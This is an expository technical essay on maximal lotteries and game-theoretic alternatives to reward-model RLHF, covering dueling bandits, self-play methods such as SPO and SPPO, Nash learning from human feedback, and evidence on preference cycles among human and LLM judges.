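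One alternative is the Copeland winner, the option that wins the most pairwise comparisons. Dudík and colleagues object that adding copies of an option can change the Copeland winner, and a large policy space may contain many identical policies. In one of their examples with five options, the fourth beats three of the other four and also has the highest Borda score. But the maximal lottery gives it no weight, because an even mixture of the first three options beats it by 1/30. In the search data, though, over 99.9 per cent of the maximal lotteries included at least one Copeland winner.

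The company may not need comparisons at all. If it will eventually show one advertisement at a time and wants as many clicks as possible, it can score each advertisement by its click rate, and scores cannot form a cycle. Comparisons make more sense for search engines, which can merge two rankings of documents into one list and record which ranking's results attract clicks. Dudík and colleagues, who discuss this example, report that such relative feedback is considerably more reliable than absolute ratings.

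### Regret

A learner's regret measures how much better it would have done with the best fixed choice. Dudík and colleagues define it for duels as

Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ ½[φₜ(π(vₜ), xₜ) + φₜ(π(vₜ), yₜ)],

where vₜ is the visitor in round t, xₜ and yₜ are the advertisements the learner shows, and φₜ gives the margins for that round. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round approaches zero. In the long run, no policy then beats the advertisements that the learner shows.

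The first algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm, Exp4.P, against each other. One copy picks the first advertisement, the other picks the second, and each receives the outcome for its own advertisement as its reward. With K advertisements and N policies, the regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √(KT ln(N/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds even if an adversary chooses the visitors and their preferences. But the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy, which is impractical when there are billions of policies.

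Their other approach shows random pairs to the first m visitors, then computes an approximate maximal lottery from the results and draws both advertisements from it for everyone else. The computation is feasible for two reasons. First, a policy affects the estimate only through the advertisements it picks for the m recorded visitors, so the N × N table reduces to m small tables, each K × K. Second, finding the best reply to a lottery is a classification problem in which each advertisement has a loss for each recorded visitor, and the best reply is the policy with the lowest total loss. Dudík and colleagues assume that existing classification software can solve this problem.

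The regret of this approach is at most a constant times K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln(N/δ))^(1/3). Exploration can add regret proportional to m, and the resulting lottery has an error proportional to K√(ln(N/δ)/m) for every later visitor. Choosing m so that the two contributions to total regret are about equal gives the bound and its exponent of 2/3.

With 10 advertisements, a million policies, a million visitors and δ = 0.01, the bound, ignoring constants, is about 0.014 per visitor for the first algorithm and 0.12 for the second. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes that the second algorithm also requires the learner to be able to separate exploration from exploitation. Dudík and colleagues point out that large companies often prefer this separation because their systems cannot adjust what they show after every click.

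### One learner instead of two

The two copies of Exp4.P play a symmetric game. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single learner playing against itself is enough. Let pₜ be the learner's lottery in round t and p̄ the average over T rounds. Each option x receives the reward φ(x, pₜ), its margin against the learner's current lottery.

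1. The learner's regret is maxₓ Σₜ φ(x, pₜ) − Σₜ φ(pₜ, pₜ), which is what the best fixed option would have earned minus what the learner earned.
2. Every lottery ties with itself, so the second sum is zero.
3. Since φ averages over the opponent's lottery, Σₜ φ(x, pₜ) = Tφ(x, p̄).
4. Therefore maxₓ φ(x, p̄) = Regret(T)/T.

The left-hand side of the last line is the exploitability of p̄, so the average lottery approaches a maximal one as fast as the regret per round approaches zero. Swamy and colleagues state the bound as twice the regret divided by T because they add what each of two players could gain by switching.

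It remains to find a procedure with low regret. Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is a standard choice:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, let pₜ(x) be x's share of the total weight.
3. Multiply x's weight by exp(ηφ(x, pₜ)), where η is a small positive step size, and go back to step 2.
4. After T rounds, return the average of the lotteries.

In the example, the learner starts with a lottery that gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. Their margins against this lottery are 1/9, −2/9 and 1/9. With η = 0.9, which is large but keeps the numbers simple, the next lottery is (0.365, 0.270, 0.365). The margins against this new lottery are 0.03, −0.24 and 0.15, so c now gains the most probability.

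The total weight shows why regret stays low. It starts at n, the number of options. Each round multiplies it by the average of exp(ηφ(x, pₜ)) over pₜ. The rewards lie between −1 and 1 and average to zero, so by a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most exp(η²/2). After T rounds the total is therefore at most n exp(η²T/2). But it is also at least the weight of any single option x, which is exp(ηTφ(x, p̄)). Taking logarithms gives

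φ(x, p̄) ≤ ln n/(ηT) + η/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(2 ln n/T), and the exploitability of the average is then at most √(2 ln n/T). With three options, 220 rounds are enough to bring it down to 0.1, and about 22,000 to reach 0.01. With a thousand options, about 1,400 rounds are enough for 0.1.

This argument also shows that a maximal lottery exists, without using the minimax theorem. Some lotteries have exploitability as close to zero as we like. Since exploitability varies continuously and the set of lotteries is closed and bounded, at least one lottery has exploitability zero.

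The company sees only one duel per visitor, so it cannot observe φ(x, pₜ), but it can estimate the rewards. It draws both advertisements from pₜ, gives the first one the result of the duel divided by its probability of being drawn, and gives the others zero. An advertisement with probability 1/10 gets a reward in about one round out of ten, but the reward is ten times as large, so the estimate is correct on average. The company also mixes a little of the uniform lottery into pₜ so that rare advertisements don't get enormous rewards. Swamy and colleagues show that the exploitability of the average still falls in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

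Exploitability falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/T, when one option beats all the others by more than Δ and no margin among the others is larger than Δ. Every reward then favours that option, so the weights of its rivals shrink exponentially relative to its own.

### The average settles while current play circles

When there is a cycle, the guarantee covers only the average lottery. In rock-paper-scissors, a multiplicative-weights learner might start from a lottery that gives rock 1/2 and paper and scissors 1/4 each. Paper then scores 1/4, scissors −1/4 and rock 0, so paper's share grows. Once paper is common, scissors does well, and after that rock does well again. The learner keeps circling the equal mixture without reaching it.

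The lottery slowly moves away from the equal mixture, which gives each option a probability of one third. Near that mixture, each update is at right angles to the line from the mixture to the current lottery. If the update is a tenth as long as that line, then by Pythagoras the new distance from the mixture is √1.01 times the old one, an increase of about 0.5 per cent.

Further from equal thirds, we can follow the product of the three probabilities, which is largest at equal thirds, where it is 1/27. The three rewards add up to zero, so the exponential factors multiply to 1 and leave the product unchanged. The weights are then divided by their total to get probabilities. This lowers the product in every round, because the average of exp(ηφ(x, pₜ)) is greater than 1 unless all the rewards are equal. With η = 0.4, the first round from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) lowers the product from 0.03125 to 0.03102.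 The average of the lotteries stays near equal thirds because the learner spends time on every side of it.

The circling may not matter to a company that shows advertisements to a stream of visitors, because the overall mix of advertisements it shows is the average of its lotteries. But it matters if someone can predict what the company will show next, or if the company stops learning and keeps its latest lottery. The company could instead store all its lotteries and draw one at random each time, but this takes far more storage when each policy is a large neural network than when it is three probabilities.

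Some methods make the current lottery converge too, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. One of them, optimistic mirror descent, treats the latest reward as a forecast of the next one. In multiplicative weights, this means replacing the reward rₜ(x) = φ(x, pₜ) with

2rₜ(x) − rₜ₋₁(x).

If paper's reward has started to fall, the formula reduces it further, so the learner changes direction before it overshoots. With updates as large as those in the Pythagoras example, the distance from the equal mixture shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per round instead of growing by that amount.

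Swamy and colleagues recommend this method for learners that observe all the rewards. For learners that see only one duel at a time, they point to a 2023 algorithm by Cai and colleagues, which also converges but more slowly. They list understanding this case better as future research.

### Learning with an urn

Under another procedure, the current lottery stays close to the maximal lottery most of the time, and nobody has to calculate rewards. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, use an urn filled with balls, each labelled with an option. They describe it as a voting method, but visitors and advertisements fit equally well. In each round:

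1. A random voter draws two balls and chooses the option she prefers, which is the winner of the round.
2. She relabels the losing ball with the winner's label and returns both balls to the urn.
3. Occasionally, with a small probability r called the mutation rate, a randomly drawn ball instead gets a random label.

They prove that for any δ and τ above zero, if r is small enough and the urn is large enough, the proportions in the urn are within δ of some maximal lottery in at least a fraction 1 − τ of rounds in the long run. This holds for any starting proportions, and their influence fades exponentially fast.

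The mutations do two jobs. First, they bring back labels that have vanished. Without them, random fluctuations would eventually eliminate all labels but one. Second, they stop the circling. In a very large urn, the share y(x) of option x changes at the rate

2(1 − r) y(x) φ(x, y) + r(1/n − y(x)),

where n is the number of options. The first term raises the share of options that do well against the current mix, as multiplicative weights does, and by itself it makes the proportions orbit the maximal lottery. The second term pulls each share towards 1/n. In rock-paper-scissors, the first term leaves the product of the three shares unchanged, and the second raises it until all three are equal. Brandl and Brandt prove that the proportions converge whatever the margins are, and that the limit approaches the set of maximal lotteries as r goes to zero.

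For any positive r, the limit differs slightly from the target. For Brandt's earlier simulation with 3,000 individuals, where r is 0.02, setting the rate of change to zero gives about 505, 980 and 1,515 individuals of the three types, instead of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. His essay prints the last target as 2,500, which must be a mistake, because the three numbers would then add up to 4,000. A smaller r reduces the bias, but if r is too small for the size of the urn, one label fills the urn most of the time.

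The urn needs little information from each voter. In one simulation, 900 voters chose among three options, one of which beat both others by two to one. The urn held 50 balls and the mutation rate was 0.02. From round 177 on, at least 45 balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds, and only 160 voters had taken part by then. Voters can also join, leave or change their minds without a restart. A voter who cares only about the current round has no reason to lie, but one who looks further ahead might gain by lying.

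The process can take much longer when preferences form a cycle. Brandl and Brandt run one example with four options for ten million rounds, with 50,000 balls in the urn. They admit that the process may choose poor options for a while and that a good approximation may require a very large urn. In their simulations, regret falls faster than the distance between the urn's proportions and the maximal lottery, so even while the proportions are far from that lottery, there may be no option that beats them by much.

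Small changes to the urn's rules change the result. If nobody relabels the losing balls and the urn starts with equal numbers of each label, how often each option wins follows its Borda score, however long the process runs. If each round adds a ball with the winner's label instead of relabeling the loser, the proportions do not converge when there is a cycle. But Laslier and Laslier proved in 2017 that they do converge if each round draws three balls and adds one for whichever label beats both others, or for a random one of the three if none does.

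Ecologists and physicists study similar processes. Allesina and Levine simulated 25,000 individuals from competing species, and the species' shares oscillated around the equilibrium. Knebel and colleagues modeled quantum particles whose distribution over states averages out to the equilibrium over time, while states outside the equilibrium's support become empty.

### Self-play in simulated tasks

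Swamy and colleagues turned self-play into a practical method called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). The learner keeps a queue of its recent attempts at a task. The reward for a new attempt is its average result in comparisons with those in the queue, which estimates φ(x, pₜ). A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts a neural network to increase this reward. Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with the reward-model approach, which fits a score to the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry curve and then maximises that score.

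Their simplest test has three options and these margins, where a, b and c are now positive numbers instead of advertisements:

| φ(row, column) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | c | −b |
| 2 | −c | 0 | a |
| 3 | b | −a | 0 |

By the rule for three-option cycles, the maximal lottery is proportional to (a, b, c). The margins could come from three groups who make up fractions a, b and c of a population. The first group prefers option 2 to 3, the second prefers 3 to 1, and the third prefers 1 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the options in the other two pairs. Oddly, each option's share of the lottery then equals the fraction of people who are indifferent between it and both other options.

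Swamy and colleagues ran both methods for 50 million steps at several settings of a, b and c, giving SPO a queue of 1,000 attempts. SPO's average choice over the whole run matched the maximal lottery almost exactly. The learner with a reward model always ended up choosing a single option, as expected from maximising a score.

If the learner constantly retrains a reward model on comparisons with its current behaviour, the model should, in theory, learn rewards similar to SPO's. Swamy and colleagues tried this. The learner settled early on an arbitrary option when they updated the reward model less often and encouraged less randomness, and training became unstable when they updated it more often.

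In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot moves on a plane, and its final position determines the comparisons. A position loses to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and being farther from the centre helps, up to a radius of 10. Since no direction is special, an equilibrium should spread the robot's final positions evenly around the circle.

SPO produced this spread only over time. At any stage of training the robot favoured one direction, and as training continued that direction moved repeatedly around the circle at a radius of about 10. This is the circling described above, and it appeared in all ten runs. In practice, SPO keeps the network that performs best on validation data instead of the average. That works if there is a best policy, but when preferences cycle, the guarantee applies only to the average.

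In the remaining tests the preferences came from a known score or rule, on simulated control tasks:

| Source of the comparisons | Result for SPO |
|---|---|
| The attempt with the higher score wins | Matched or beat the reward model |
| The same, with some answers reversed at random | Similar on some tasks, noticeably worse on others |
| High score wanted, but with a cap on the last quarter of the attempt | Consistently learned to slow down near the end, where the reward model often failed |

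A single score explains all the comparisons in the first set of tasks, which should suit a reward model, yet SPO used about 1 million comparisons and the reward model used 2.5 million. Swamy and colleagues did not try to minimise either number. The second result shows that fitting a score helps by averaging out random mistakes, whereas SPO uses each answer as given. In the third test, the reward model was at a disadvantage from the start because it scored each moment separately and so could not easily represent a rule about only part of an attempt.

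These 2024 experiments used programmed comparisons instead of human judges. Swamy and colleagues did not test language models, but they list three later papers from the same year that use self-play to train them. Those papers, by Calandriello et al., Rosset et al. and Gao et al., differ mainly in how they update the model.

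## Language models trained on human comparisons

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability and answers by drawing one, so its output is already a lottery over responses. After the initial training, developers adjust these probabilities, partly by showing people two responses to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. Developers usually rely on a score to make use of these comparisons, but they can instead train the model towards the equilibrium.

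### The usual method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, trace it to a 2017 paper by Christiano et al. and to the work that led to ChatGPT. In the first stage, developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response y a score r(y). They choose the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry curve. In the second stage, they adjust the language model π to maximise

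Σᵧ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σᵧ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is zero if the two models agree and grows as π departs from the reference. τ sets the weight of this penalty, which makes the model less likely to exploit errors in the scores. At the optimum, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), so as τ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest score.

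Which response gets the highest score if no score fits the comparisons? Suppose people compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit, the number of wins that the curve predicts for each response equals the number it actually has:

Σ_z P(y beats z) = Σ_z 1/(1 + e^−[r(y) − r(z)]).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the response with the highest average win rate, which is again the Borda winner, gets the highest score.

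Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They invented a population in which two of every five people rank the colours red, green, blue and the other three rank them blue, red, green. They drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train copies of the model to name a favourite colour. A majority ranks blue first, but red has the higher Borda score, 7 to 6. The RLHF copy answered red almost every time, while a copy trained with SPO, Swamy and colleagues' self-play method, answered blue. When the researchers left green out of the comparisons, the RLHF copy switched to blue.

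They also tried a population whose majorities form a cycle. The copy trained with SPO answered with each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy always answered green. The three colours' true scores are equal, so chance in sampling and training decides which one comes out slightly ahead, and maximisation then makes the model choose that colour every time. These experiments confirm the theory, but they use only three one-word answers, so they don't test whether it matters for ordinary responses.

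### Two models in competition

The alternative replaces the score with P(y ≻ z), the probability that a random person prefers y to z. Two language models compete, and each tries to produce the response that people prefer:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Since φ(y, z) = 2P(y ≻ z) − 1, the solution is a maximal lottery. The models can answer each prompt differently, so each prompt has its own lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that indifference does no harm if people choose at random between responses they like equally, because each tie then counts as half a win for each response.

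Wang and colleagues proposed this target in 2023 for learners that take many steps. They proved that if people judge only the final state, two copies of an existing algorithm can find the von Neumann winner by playing each other, each treating the other as an unpredictable source of rewards. An earlier method by Chen et al. needed too much computation even for small problems.

Later that year, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the game to language models and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Wu and colleagues report that Munos's team found this model predicted preferences more accurately than a Bradley–Terry score did. This advantage doesn't have to come from cycles, since a network may compare two texts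 more accurately when it processes them together. Munos and colleagues also proved that their algorithm's latest policy converges, but only for a policy that stores a separate probability for every response. For real language models, they used an approximation that samples one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Several self-play methods followed in 2024. Wu and colleagues developed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) independently of Swamy and colleagues' SPO, which has the same full name. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, using 60,000 prompts and a small existing preference model called PairRM. The trained model won 28.5 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for response length. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they reached 38.8 per cent. Both figures are more than 11 percentage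 points above the original models'.

### What the penalty does to the equilibrium

In practice, developers usually penalise both players for departing from the reference model. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, write the first player's payoff as

J(p, q) = P(p ≻ q) − τ KL(p ‖ p_ref) + τ KL(q ‖ p_ref).

They state that this game has a unique equilibrium. The divergence curves strictly upwards, so each player has only one best reply to any opposing strategy. Suppose p and q are both equilibrium strategies. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so p and q are both best replies to q, and therefore p = q.

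The equilibrium is the lottery p* that is the best reply to itself. By the same formula as for a reward model, with the win rate against p* in place of the score,

p*(y) is proportional to p_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ p*)/τ).

Without the penalty, the game does not determine how probability is divided between identical responses. With it, two identical responses keep the proportions they had in the reference model, because they have the same win rate.

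The price is that p* is no longer exactly a maximal lottery. Take Brandt's three-option cycle again, with a reference model that gives a, b and c equal probability:

| τ | a | b | c | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.171 | 0.322 | 0.506 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.256 | 0.509 | 0.071 |

The effect is larger if the reference model rarely gives the response that people prefer. Suppose people prefer a to b three times in four, but the reference model produces a only 1 per cent of the time. The penalised equilibrium multiplies the odds of a by exp(φ(a, b)/2τ). With τ = 0.1, this factor is e^2.5, or about 12, which raises the probability of a to only 11 per cent. With τ = 0.01, the probability is almost 1.

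There is also a limit to how badly p* can lose when the penalty is ignored. If a rival draws only from a set of responses with total probability s under the reference model, and keeps the reference model's proportions, its divergence from the reference is ln(1/s). Since p* never loses the penalised game, this rival can beat it by a margin of at most 2τ ln(1/s). With τ = 0.01, a rival drawing from a set that the reference model produces 1 per cent of the time can win by no more than about 0.09. The bound is useless for a single long response, because its probability under any language model is minute. Common kinds of response can therefore beat the penalised equilibrium only narrowly, if at all, but an excellent and improbable response might beat it easily.

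Maura-Rivero and colleagues complain that the penalty leaves RLHF halfway between a model that only imitates text and one that follows people's preferences. The penalty has the same effect on the game's solution.

### One round of training

Hu and colleagues apply the penalised game to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The options are now images, and the prompt is a description of the image that the user wants. If pₛ is the current model, the theory's next model is proportional to

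p_ref(y)^γ pₛ(y)^(1−γ) exp(P(y ≻ pₛ)/η), with γ = τ/η.

The number η sets the penalty for departing from the current model, so a larger η means smaller steps. If an update leaves the model unchanged, the formula reduces to the condition for p* above, so training can settle only at the penalised equilibrium. The update rule is a version of multiplicative weights with a pull towards the reference model.

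Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible images, so Hu and colleagues work with pairs:

1. The current model generates eight images for a prompt.
2. Five automatic scorers each rank the eight. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner w, and the one with the worst becomes the loser l.
3. The formula gives a target for the ratio of the two images' probabilities, in which the total over all images cancels:

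   ln[p(w)/p(l)] = γ ln[p_ref(w)/p_ref(l)] + (1 − γ) ln[pₛ(w)/pₛ(l)] + [P(w ≻ pₛ) − P(l ≻ pₛ)]/η.

4. Estimating the two win rates in the last term would take many more comparisons. Hu and colleagues leave that term out and let h be the amount by which the new model's log ratio exceeds the first two terms. They then adjust the model to reduce −ln σ(βh), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and β is a constant. This loss falls as h rises, so it pushes the winner's probability up relative to the loser's.
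5. The probability of an image is itself too hard to calculate, so they use how accurately the model predicts the noise added to it, at a randomly chosen step.
6. The adjusted model becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

As an example of step 3, suppose the reference model makes w and l equally likely, the current model makes w twice as likely as l, and γ and η are both 1/2. The first two terms then give a ratio of √2, or about 1.4. If w beats the current model's images 70 per cent of the time and l beats them 40 per cent of the time, the last term adds 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to the logarithm of the ratio, which raises the target ratio to about 2.6. The loss in step 4 pushes the ratio above 1.4 but does not specify how far.

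Wu and colleagues keep the win rates but leave out the reference model. They treat each response separately and change the logarithm of its probability in proportion to P(y ≻ pₛ) − ½. The ½ replaces the normalising constant, which is a reasonable approximation for small steps because a model wins exactly half the time against itself.

### Fresh data or equilibrium?

Hu and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, and compared their method with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits a Bradley–Terry score and maximises it in a single step, without a separate reward model. The online version also trains on new images from the current model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the original generator, averaged over the five scorers:

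| Generator and test prompts | Online DPO | Nash method |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| SD 1.5, Parti-Prompts | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| SD 1.5, HPSV2 | 75.8 | 78.9 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2 | 77.7 |
| SDXL, Parti-Prompts | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| SDXL, HPSV2 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

Most of the improvement over the original generators therefore comes from features that both methods share, and the Nash method adds 1.5 to 5 percentage points. Fresh data alone isn't enough, since a model that learned only to imitate the winning images won about 51 per cent of comparisons with SD 1.5 and 38 to 43 per cent with SDXL.

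The same five scorers were used to choose the training pairs and evaluate the results, so the figures measure how highly each method's images rate with these scorers. People might judge the images differently. The scorers also disagreed. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, scored the Nash method's images higher than the original SDXL's in only 46 per cent of comparisons on Parti-Prompts.

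The remaining points probably do not come from the equilibrium. In Hu and colleagues' formula, online DPO is the case γ = 1, where the previous model has no influence. They tried several values of γ on SD 1.5, and the middle value did best on most measures. The average ImageReward score, for example, was 0.69 for γ = 1, 0.89 for γ = 1/2 and 0.81 for γ = 1/9. This suggests that keeping the new model close to both the reference and the previous model helps, which could be true even if all preferences came from a single score.

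Another test by Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. An earlier method fits the target in step 3 with a squared error, which the theory justifies if the winner of each pair is chosen with the probability that people prefer it. Hu and colleagues always pair the best of eight images with the worst, which violates that assumption. When they used the squared error anyway, the results were substantially worse, so their successful version is the one further from the equilibrium calculation.

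Online DPO is also closer to the game than its Bradley–Terry formula suggests. When all the comparisons are between the current model's own responses, the fitted score ranks those responses by their win rate against the current model. The argument is the same as for the Borda score, with the model's probabilities in place of equal weights. If such training converged without a penalty, every response the model still gave would tie on average with the model's own distribution of responses, as in a maximal lottery. Ordinary methods may therefore approach the equilibrium by using fresh data, and the equilibrium approach differs most from training on a reward model that developers fit once and never update.

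Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with repeated rounds of DPO and of a related method, IPO. As training against PairRM continued, the DPO and IPO models tended to get worse on other benchmarks, while the SPPO models kept improving. This comparison controls for fresh data better than one with a fixed dataset would. But SPPO also uses a different loss, which alone could explain the difference. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that losses based on pairs can widen the gap in probability between two responses without making the better one more likely.

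These benchmarks also don't measure the equilibrium's guarantee, which is an expected win rate of at least half against any opponent. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4-Turbo as the opponent in every comparison, and Hu and colleagues use the original generator. A high win rate against one fixed opponent is evidence only that the model does well against that opponent. To estimate how exploitable a finished model is, researchers would have to train new opponents against it.

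### Do the comparisons contain cycles?

If people's comparisons fit a single score, solving the unpenalised game and maximising that score lead to the same response. The case for the game therefore depends partly on how common cycles are.

The best measurements come from language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked a judge to compare each pair of responses from three models to the same instruction. They presented each pair in both orders, twice each, and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three responses formed a cycle on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, depending on the models. Cycles were most common when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent for every set of models, close to the 25 per cent expected from a judge that flipped a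 coin for each pair.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles are probably mostly noise and bias. Swapping the order of the responses in each pair reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96 per cent of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but some of its cycles occurred even when all three preferences stayed the same after the swap. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the responses are of similar quality, as May's students did when comparing marriage partners.

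Changing the prompt did not help much. A checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its bias towards one position but produced more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way of cleaning the data used to train judges, also treats these cycles as errors. On that view, an equilibrium of the judge's preferences would preserve those errors.

When Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions, they no longer found cycles among any three of the 20 models. They recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry score to the results. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with people's ranking on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval. A score therefore seems adequate for ranking these models. Training is different because it raises or lowers the probability of individual responses to individual prompts,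 where the cycles did occur. Both judges are now old, and the stronger one produced far fewer cycles, so current judges may produce fewer still.

The evidence about human annotators is more indirect. Wu and colleagues motivate their method with Tversky's experiment on gambles, and Hu and colleagues cite May's experiment. Both experiments used options chosen to produce cycles. A cycle can appear in annotations only if people compare all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot contain one.

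Even if a dataset contains a cycle, it can have several causes:

- **Noise.** Random errors alone can produce a cycle, which should disappear when the same comparisons are repeated.
- **Different people for different pairs.** Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses a, b, c, 20 per cent rank them b, c, a, and 20 per cent rank them c, a, b. A majority prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, so there is no cycle. But if only people from the two smaller groups happen to compare a with c, c wins and the data contain one.
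- **A majority cycle.** The same people compare every pair and the majorities still form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.
- **A cycle in one person's preferences.** This takes repeated answers from the same person.

The game is a reasonable response to the last two. A fitted score is better for the first because it averages out mistakes, as Swamy and colleagues' control experiments suggested. The second requires better data, because no training method can recover unrecorded opinions.

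### How likely are majority cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that majority cycles are almost inevitable when there are many possible responses. They prove that, without ties, some score agrees with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. They also show that if there is any cycle, there is a cycle of three responses. In a longer cycle, if the third response beats the first, the first three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, leaving out the second gives a shorter cycle, and the same argument applies again.

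They then suppose that at least three people each rank n responses at random, with all rankings equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. For example, three people form a cycle over three given responses with probability 1/18. If 300 responses are divided into 100 non-overlapping groups of three, the rankings within each group are independent of those in the others, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3 per cent.

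Such cycles don't affect the equilibrium if there is a Condorcet winner, but Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three people, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make it about ten times less likely. With more people, the probability falls faster, at a rate that approaches 1/n. This remains true even if some responses are better than others, provided that their quality, measured by a weight in the ranking model, stays within fixed limits.

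The theorems are correct about their model, but they don't establish how often real preferences cycle. Under the fixed limits, as n grows there are ever more rivals of comparable quality, and each person's ranking of them is largely random. This is plausible if most of the rivals are paraphrases of the same good answer. Cycles among paraphrases are likely, but it makes little difference which one the user receives. The result would matter more for responses that differ in substance, but there may be few serious candidates of that kind. For three responses, Liu and colleagues find that about 6 per cent of possible divisions of opinion produce a cycle, if every division is equally likely.

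### Majorities, minorities and variety

Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes at least three responses if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner. Even then, fully optimising a reward model normally leads to a single response. They conclude that the game can preserve minority preferences.

That conclusion seems too generous, because the unpenalised equilibrium is as strictly majoritarian here as in the assembly. If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two answers to a political question, it gives that answer every time, as a reward model does. When there is a cycle, the variety does reflect real disagreement, but each response's share depends on the margins in the pairwise comparisons, not on how many people like that response best.

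Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much depends on using the raw probabilities as payoffs. They replace P(y ≻ z) with Ψ(P(y ≻ z)) for some function Ψ and examine which functions keep the game's good properties, assuming no ties. The equilibrium always selects a Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

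A preference model can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly predicts which response each majority prefers and treats identical responses as tied.

Smith consistency, a stronger requirement, means that the equilibrium uses only responses in the top cycle. For continuous Ψ, it also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), so the payoff must be skew-symmetric, like φ, apart from a constant. A judge that favours whichever response comes first can break this condition, because its two estimates for a pair need not add up to 1. Averaging over both orders, as Xu and colleagues did, restores it.

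The log odds, Ψ(t) = ln[t/(1 − t)], also satisfy both conditions. With this Ψ, the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and still selects from the top cycle if they don't. The game could therefore be used as an extension of the standard method. But the two conditions don't determine the exact probabilities within a cycle, which depend on Ψ.

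Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth and learnable Ψ guarantees that such a game has a unique equilibrium that achieves preference matching, even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Preference matching requires the language model's output to reproduce the division of opinion, so if people prefer one of two responses 75 per cent of the time, the language model must give that response 75 per cent of the time.

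A score can do this easily. With τ = 1 and a reference model that gives all responses equal probability, the usual objective makes each response's probability proportional to e^r, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry division. Adding the penalty to the original game doesn't produce the same division. For two responses and an even reference model, τ ≈ 0.23 turns a 75 per cent preference into a 75 per cent share, but a 90 per cent preference into only an 85 per cent share.

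Whether matching is desirable depends on the prompt. On a question about taste or politics, a model that matches the division of opinion gives minority views a share of its answers, which the maximal lottery would not do. But if a quarter of people prefer a false answer to a factual question, a matching model would give that answer a quarter of the time.
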